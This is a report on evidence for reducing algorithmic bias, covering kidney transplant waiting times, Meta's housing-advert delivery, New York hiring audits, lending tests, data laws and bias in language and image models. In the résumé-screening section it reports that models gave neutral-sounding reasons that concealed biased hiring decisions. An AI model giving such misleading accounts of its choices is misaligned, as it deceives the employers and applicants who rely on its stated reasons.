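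In 2021, two medical societies recommended a formula that used only creatinine, age and sex. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for distributing donated organs, banned race-based formulas from July 2022. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes a policy that gave eligible patients the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral formula. The policy took effect in January 2023, and UNOS's *Implementation notice* gave transplant programmes a year to check their lists and submit corrections.

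Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results among 181,314 candidates, 31% of whom were Black. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received wait-time corrections by June 2025. The median correction was 1.7 years, and the corrections totaled 51,061 years.

The researchers used an interrupted time series, which projects the pre-policy trend forward and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The change among all other candidates was 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Transplant rates then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month in both groups, so the decline does not suggest that the benefit of the correction wore off.

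The comparison is imperfect because all these patients compete for the same kidneys. If every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for other candidates, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings, but the study found no such drop. Nobody assigned the corrections at random, so another change in early 2023 that affected Black candidates differently could also have contributed. Even so, this is strong evidence of a benefit by the standards of fairness research, because the study measured transplants, which patients urgently need.

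The transplant network changed a formula and then repaired some of the damage the old one had done. It did not rebalance a dataset or correct any labels, so the case is not evidence about training data. Removing race from the formula helped because the race term caused the delays, but hospitals still needed to know which patients were Black to find those who deserved a correction. The case therefore doesn't show that developers should delete every record of race.

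### Meta's system for housing adverts

A landlord who advertises on Facebook can ask to reach everyone in a city, but Meta's software decides which of those people see the advert. Whenever there is space to show one, the software holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

If the software predicts that white users are more likely to click on the landlord's advert, it will tend to show the advert to more white users, even though the landlord never asked for this.

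In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over discrimination in housing adverts and settled the case within a week. The Justice Department's summary gives the penalty as $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta also agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. The system compares each group's share of the eligible audience with its share of the advert's impressions. (Each time the advert appears on someone's screen counts as one impression.) The variance is half the sum of the differences:

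variance = ½ × Σ |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

If men and women each make up half the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta would have to shift 10% of the impressions from women to men to remove it. The system tries to do this by raising or lowering the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. Users report their own sex, but Meta keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

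The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the government's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024.

| Variance | Share of adverts required | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| By sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
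| By sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| By estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| By estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse compared the results with the targets, not with what would have happened without the system. Guidehouse also relied on totals that Meta supplied, so it could do little to check who had seen the adverts.

Imana and colleagues made the missing comparison by buying adverts themselves. They ran each advert twice, for a day and with a budget of $20 each time, and declared one copy to be a housing advert, which switched the system on. They ran 36 of these paired tests, half measuring race and half measuring sex. None of the adverts was actually for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare all housing adverts.

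The system reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests. Variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests even without the system, so Meta might have come close to some of its targets for sex anyway.

The researchers could not see the make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average results of the adverts that used the system. This makes those adverts look close to the target almost automatically. The change in the audience of one hair product advert is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the estimate. Black users made up 60% to 65% of that audience without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

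Adverts that used the correction reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, fewer people in both groups saw it, which is an example of levelling down. Larger campaigns might give different results.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to extend the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not cover. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black. They tested only one advert, three times in each category, but the result suggests that Meta did more where it had a legal obligation.

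The settlement's targets also have weaknesses. They count impressions rather than people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has zero variance by sex, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. The targets also give every advert equal weight, however many impressions it receives. Using data on 32,867 political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt the largest 19%, which accounted for 79% of all impressions, and still meet a target of 81%. Their calculation does not show that Meta does this.

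Advertisers could instead run a separate campaign for each group and divide their budget between the campaigns. In tests by Imana and colleagues, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that the advertiser could also choose what counts as a fair audience, such as one that matches the local population.

It is unclear whether Meta still uses its system. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. *Into the Unknown*, from the month before, describes the system as operating. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated the same month, requires advertisers to declare housing adverts and prevents them from selecting an audience by sex or postcode, but it does not mention the system. There appears to have been no public announcement about the system's future since the oversight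 was due to end.

### Why evidence of reduced harm is rare

The three cases differed most in what anyone could measure.

| | Smart Check | Kidney waiting times | Housing adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Caseworkers' earlier decisions | Trends before the policy, and other candidates | Paired adverts bought by outside researchers |
| Information about groups | City records | Patients' recorded race | Self-reported sex and estimated race |
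| Outcome | Wrongful flags | Transplants | Who saw an advert |

Organizations usually change a system for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned each new application to the model or a caseworker, then had staff judge the result without knowing which had screened it. To find out what both had missed, it would also have had to investigate some applications that neither had flagged. That would have subjected more people to the needless investigations the city was trying to prevent.

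Information about groups is often missing or hard for outsiders to obtain. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists both problems among its five research priorities. Amsterdam was unusually open, but data protection law prevented it from giving reporters individual records. Instead, the city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

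Even good data on errors may reveal little about harm. Amsterdam's criterion counts all wrongful flags equally, though one might lead to a quick check of paperwork and another to a home visit and a delayed payment that pushes the applicant into debt. Meta's figures show who saw an advert but not who found a home. Khazanchi and colleagues could get closer to measuring the effect on people's lives because the transplant system already recorded who received a kidney. A welfare office could similarly record how long each investigation delayed a payment and whether the applicant fell into debt.

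## Laws that require documentation and bias tests

Meta corrected how it delivered housing adverts because a legal settlement required it to. Some governments have also begun to legally require practices that researchers had recommended. New York City makes employers test hiring software for bias, California makes developers of generative AI describe their training data, and the European Union will make developers of high-risk systems examine theirs. American lenders have had a broader duty not to discriminate since the 1970s, so they have had much longer to work out how to comply.

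### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that scores or screens candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if it has undergone a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

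The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The four-fifths rule uses the same comparison, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

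For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 15 of whom are men. The audit would report a ratio of 1, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

The law also leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, so two employers with the same software can have different duties.

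### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about employers of less qualified workers.

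These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition or notified candidates by email. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

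An employer with a poor result has a reason not to publish it, because the penalty for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Yet Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among the 386 in the published audits. Selective publication would explain the difference, though the researchers could not prove it.

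Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be reconciled with the earlier result because one audit can contain dozens of ratios for different combinations of race and sex, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough for the audit to be included in the 53%.

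The ratios are often unreliable because the race or sex of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and half of the most-selected group, which gives the first group a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would fall to 45 of 150 and its ratio to 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

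Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing people. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if they assumed the worst case for every group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so they cannot show whether the real tool is biased.

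### How the city enforced the law

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

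DCWP agreed to make most of the recommended changes and may now be better able to carry them out. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, but it would not by itself make them better at finding bias.

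### How pooled figures hide gaps

The city's rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, including records for different jobs. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), the economist Sarah Bana says this could hide bias, for example in a tool that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

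| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, for group A |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, for group B |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested for hidden gaps in about 4.2 million real applications from pymetrics, a company that used online games to screen applicants for 156 employers. Its models learned to distinguish people already doing a job from random people in its database, and recommended applicants who played like the existing staff. The company also tried to remove bias from each model.

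When the researchers pooled all the positions, pymetrics appeared to pass. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. They then examined each position separately and counted "adverse impact" when a ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
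| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The figure in the third row is much higher than the one in the second because the positions with adverse impact attracted more applications than average. This may be partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect among more people.

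Bana told Dunham that the warehouse and finance example roughly matched the pattern they found, but the gaps did not cancel out as neatly as in the table. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling mostly diluted the gaps against Black and Asian applicants with results from positions where the gap was smaller or absent.

The study is limited as evidence about Local Law 144 because the applications date from 2018 to 2022, before the law took effect, and the researchers did not test any audit carried out under it. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race. The researchers also couldn't see whom the employers hired or how well anyone would have done the job. But a position received 2,404 applications on average, so a person was unlikely to reconsider an applicant the software had rejected. Adverse impact does not prove that anyone acted illegally, since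 an employer might be able to justify some of the gaps.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately. Such audits would need rules to account for chance, because an auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by luck. When the researchers corrected for this, the share of positions that appeared to have an adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%.

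Even an audit of each position covers only one stage of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired. That difference was not statistically significant, but pay gaps between men and women remained within 15 of 20 sectors. Local Law 144 would not require an auditor to check for these pay gaps.

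### How American lenders test their models

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 ban disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Courts have also applied both laws to disparate impact, which means disadvantaging a protected group without a sufficient business reason, even unintentionally.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders respond to these laws. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the laws described a compliance unit. Typically, a lender first ranks its models by risk, giving the closest attention to those that approve loans or set prices. Staff then look for inputs that reveal a protected trait. Some lenders keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need further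 study and a green list of those with a clear connection to creditworthiness.

For the riskiest models, lenders also compare results between groups. Most don't record customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described in a white paper. The interviewees considered the method imperfect, but the regulator's apparent approval was enough to make it standard. Regulators gave much less guidance on how large a gap between groups was acceptable, so practices varied.

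One lender compared the default rates its model predicted for Black and white borrowers with their past default rates. If the model did not widen the historical gap, the lender considered the risk low. This test is reasonable if past defaults are a fair measure of creditworthiness. But if Black borrowers defaulted more often partly because lenders had given them more expensive loans, a model could reproduce the effects of that treatment and still pass.

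When a model fails a bias test, many lenders look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", one that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. They usually remove one input at a time and retrain, so a model with 50 inputs would yield 50 alternatives. But dropping a single proxy often changes little, and one engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer worked. A few lenders build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

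The ban on disparate treatment makes the search for less biased models harder. Many lenders interpret it as a reason to keep information about race from the people who build their models. A separate team runs the bias tests, and in some companies the builders can't see the results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Lenders also avoid many of the fairness algorithms that researchers have proposed. For example, separate thresholds for each racial group, like those in the lending simulation by Hardt and colleagues, would use race openly in every decision.

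Executives can reject a fairer model, and interviewees said their companies would accept almost no loss in performance. One described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that companies let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

Interviewees gave regular inspections most of the credit for the work that does happen. Financial regulators can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) relies almost entirely on complaints, as DCWP did. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". This is more believable because lenders have little to gain from admitting it. One engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex bias because regulators seemed satisfied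 with that, although the law covers other traits.

These interviews are good evidence that supervision leads companies to set up teams, run tests and keep records. They don't show how many borrowers received a loan, or a cheaper one, as a result. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through their own professional contacts, and people who agree to discuss fair lending may work at companies that take it more seriously than others do.

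### Rules about training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies at an earlier stage than New York's audits or the lenders' tests. It requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent or reduce them, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developer of the US health-care score, for example, would have had to state that it used cost as a measure of medical need.

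The Act also requires something like a datasheet. Developers' technical documentation must describe where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. Regulators can ask for it, but developers need not publish it, so outside researchers may find compliance as hard to study as they did in New York.

European data protection law restricts the use of personal information that developers often need to check for bias, so Article 10 makes an exception. Developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

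Bommasani and colleagues think that hiring tools like those of pymetrics would probably count as high-risk. Developers don't have to comply with Article 10 until December 2027, because the deadline was postponed, so nobody can yet study whether the requirement works.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources, its approximate size, when it was collected, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The first disclosures were general, which the law allows because it requires only a "high-level summary". Developers do not have to say which groups the data under-represent or whether the labels are biased. A developer could therefore comply fully and still tell readers no more than most voluntary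 dataset cards do about which people the system might fail.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Colorado went further than New York or California. Its 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, intentional or not. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but objected that it regulated results regardless of intent. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and have since revised it.

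The federal government has moved against disparate-impact rules more broadly. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to make enforcing them a low priority. The order argued that such rules push employers to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits, when the law should protect individuals from being treated differently. The CFPB has since removed disparate-impact liability from its main regulation on equal credit. Black and colleagues point out that this change does not settle what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact. Employers likewise remained open to lawsuits after the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines.

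Supporters of disparate-impact rules reply that intent is a poor test for software. The health-care score disadvantaged Black patients without anyone needing to intend it, and the company that sold it could have truthfully denied any such intent. A rule about results gives companies a reason to look for such problems, while still letting an employer or lender justify a disparity on business grounds.

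The compliance studies offer some evidence for each side. Wright and colleagues say that employers and developers have strong incentives to aim for a ratio of 0.8, which supports the critics' claim that a numerical rule of thumb can become a target. But Black and colleagues found lenders rejecting fairer models over tiny losses in performance, and one lawyer saw no expectation that lenders should make unprofitable decisions. In lending, at least, the rules do not seem to have forced companies to give up much accuracy for equal results. The critics' case is stronger when a company adjusts its decisions by race to reach a number than when it switches to a model that predicts equally well and excludes fewer people.

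The two sides also differ over who should be responsible. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, although vendors usually control the software and the data. Derek Mobley sued Workday, saying he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies using its software. A federal judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer in the case because it screens applicants for its clients. Dunham reports that Bana still expects employers to carry the legal risk.

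### Whether a legal duty has reduced harm

None of these studies links a documentation or testing law to fewer people being unfairly refused a job or a loan. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

A vendor's records could help answer the question. Researchers could compare the same tool's recommendations for jobs in New York and other cities, before and after July 2023. If the gaps narrowed only in New York, the law would be a likely cause. The researchers would need to include employers that stopped using the tool there and find out whom those employers hired without it. The pymetrics records are detailed enough for such a comparison, but they end about six months before the law took effect.

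The kidney transplant network's policy, which required hospitals to correct a specific harm, is still the best evidence that a binding rule helped people. New York's law does not require employers to close the gap they must measure.

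## Language and image generators trained on web data

A bias audit under New York's law counts whom a tool selects, which works for software that performs a single task. But a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a reply to almost any request, and an image generator makes a picture from almost any description. An employer might use one language model to screen résumés, draft references and answer legal questions.

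The earlier methods are hard to apply to language and image generators. Their web data are too vast to check by hand, and balancing the data for one use may not help with another. An auditor also can't calculate a false positive rate for generated reference letters, because a letter has no single correct version.

Developers can still intervene at several points. They filter the web text before pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in that text. They then train the model further, often using people's judgements of its answers (human feedback). Developers and users can also put instructions in the prompt, the text the model responds to.

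### Removing gender from word vectors

Researchers had to deal with unlabelled data well before chatbots became popular. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a word embedding made from Google News. Subtracting one word's vector (its list of numbers) from another's can capture how the words are related, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title. Existing fairness methods were little help because an embedding doesn't classify people.

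Their solution was geometric. Each word is an arrow of length 1. The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found the direction g that best summarized the differences within the pairs. They then removed this direction from every word that should be neutral:

new w = w − (w · g)g

Here w · g measures how far the word w points along the gender direction. Finally, they stretched the arrow back to length 1.

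In an invented example with two dimensions, the first number is a word's position along the gender direction. "She" is (0.6, 0.8), "he" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96), so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.94 to "she" and 0.60 to "he". Setting the first number to zero and rescaling the vector to length 1 turns "nurse" into (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0.8 to both. The real embedding remained useful for standard language tasks, and people who rated its analogies found fewer stereotypes.

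Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender bias in word embeddings remained after correction. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original embedding and used a program to sort their corrected versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on the corrected versions of 1,000 words also predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

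The correction made "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she" but left it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A résumé screener could use such clusters as a proxy for gender. Gonen and Goldberg showed that gender information survived the correction, but they did not test a screener or show that anyone was harmed.

### Overt and hidden bias

Language models can have a similar problem. They may describe a group favourably when a question names it, but treat people worse when other cues indicate that they belong to that group.

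Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested this with African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also used tweets in each dialect that did not match in meaning. They asked 12 models about the writer of each text, without mentioning race.

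When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, its top words included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time for texts in African American English and 62.1% for texts in standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

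The researchers examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0, but for writers of the dialect it rose only from −1.1 to −1.0. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that feedback corrected only the bias that raters could easily recognize.

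Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast without using dialect. GPT-4 did very well on existing bias tests. When a question gave too little information to say which of two people had done something, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the psychologists' word-association test that Caliskan and colleagues had used on embeddings. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to write one of them beside each word in a list. The score is:

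bias = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit it − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype. Across eight models, the researchers found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also found bias in decisions. GPT-4 tended to choose Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management, and to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's job. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time.

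These tests leave a model little room to give a neutral answer. They also use ambiguous words such as "black" and "dark", whose negative meanings unrelated to race could inflate some scores. The decisions about jobs and workshops are better evidence of possible harm because they resemble choices a user might ask a model to make.

### What changed in newer models

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the association test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. It compared immediate answers with those given after step-by-step reasoning.

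| Models | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning can help, because it comes from the same model with reasoning on and off, whereas the GPT row compares two different models. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, so it probably didn't just weaken associations of every kind.

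Bias against African American English has been more persistent. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on short texts written in both African American English and standard English. Although the hireability test used only 15 pairs of texts, every model was less likely to judge a writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. The gap for professional tone was 77 points. This larger gap is harder to interpret because many workplaces treat standard English as the professional norm, whether or not they should.

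In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the translated tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias was generally larger when a model was shown both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialects in these direct comparisons increased the bias further in two of the models. Hofmann and colleagues had found favourable associations when they made race explicit, but they named African Americans, not their dialect. Feedback that discourages insults to a group may not reduce bias against its dialect.

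Kondapally and colleagues also trained one model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. When the model rated tweets separately, this training narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others. Results were also mixed when the model compared tweets directly.

Some newer models do better when identity is implied by something other than dialect. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a group with questions that only imply it. Three commercial models had nearly the same bias scores on both, but they were less accurate when the group was implied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on questions without enough information fell from 97% to 76% because it more often picked a person instead of declining to answer, though its mistakes were less likely to follow stereotypes.

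### Résumés with different names

The results have changed most in tests that swap the name on a résumé. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black on one and distinctively white on the other. The models answered "yes" or "no" on whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. A similar test for gender used 13 of the models.

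| Model | Race gap in invitations | Gender gap in invitations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 points in favour of white names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.8 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white names or men. Every later model either favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant racial gap. Gao and colleagues think that training after pretraining first reversed the original bias and has since moved some models towards neutrality. They consider a preference in either direction unfair.

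*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that the size of the gap between groups of candidates in hiring decisions depended on the prompt. Leading models showed little bias in simple tests that included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts kept that instruction but added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black or female candidates. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias.

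Other studies find bias against women or Black applicants. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable separate effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A model could therefore be more likely to recommend a woman for an interview but suggest a lower salary for her.

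*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes two earlier audits that also disagree with each other. Wilson and Caliskan tested embeddings that match résumés to jobs and found that they favored white names in 85% of comparisons. An and colleagues tested chatbots and found that they gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. Averaging across both sexes could hide a disadvantage for Black men.

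Researchers disagree about what such tests reveal. Gao and colleagues treat a gap between otherwise identical résumés as discrimination by the model. Keita and colleagues caution that the gap may have other causes, since rewording the prompt or editing parts of a résumé unrelated to identity can also change the result. Törnberg accepts that models now favour minority names but doubts that this reflects a general change. All 19 models in Törnberg's study rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, yet 18 rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias auditors check most often and left related stereotypes in place.

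The reversal seems real, because three teams using different prompts found it. The claim that models have changed steadily is weaker, since Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023. None of these teams studied an employer's hiring system, so the gaps do not show how many people lost an interview.

Removing names from résumés reduces gender bias more reliably than telling a model to ignore gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that, in a test with Japanese résumés, an instruction to disregard gender failed in all five models, while deleting the name removed nearly all of the preference for women. Other details can still reveal a candidate's identity. Karvonen and Marks found racial bias when an anonymous résumé mentioned membership in a historically Black college's alumni group.

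Karvonen and Marks's remedy resembles the one for word vectors. They found the direction that separates Black from white applicants, or male from female, in a model's internal calculations, and moved every applicant's representation to the midpoint along it. This usually cut the gap to under one percentage point and always to below 2.5. Gonen and Goldberg's objection may still apply, because traces of race or gender could remain elsewhere in the calculations. But Karvonen and Marks measured the model's decisions, which matter more to applicants than those traces. An employer who rents a closed model over the internet can't make this change, because it requires access to the model's internals.

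### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

In 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Varying the race of people in pictures makes sense for a request such as "a doctor", since web images of doctors may show mostly white men, but doing so for every request makes some of the pictures historically inaccurate. This is an example of overcorrection, in which a remedy for one bias produces a new error.

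Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that such mistakes come from treating every distinction between groups as unfair. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. The researchers wrote 16,000 questions, and the answers to half of them depend on the group. For example, US law may let a synagogue consider only Reform Jews when hiring a director, but a model that treats all religions alike would answer that the synagogue can't.

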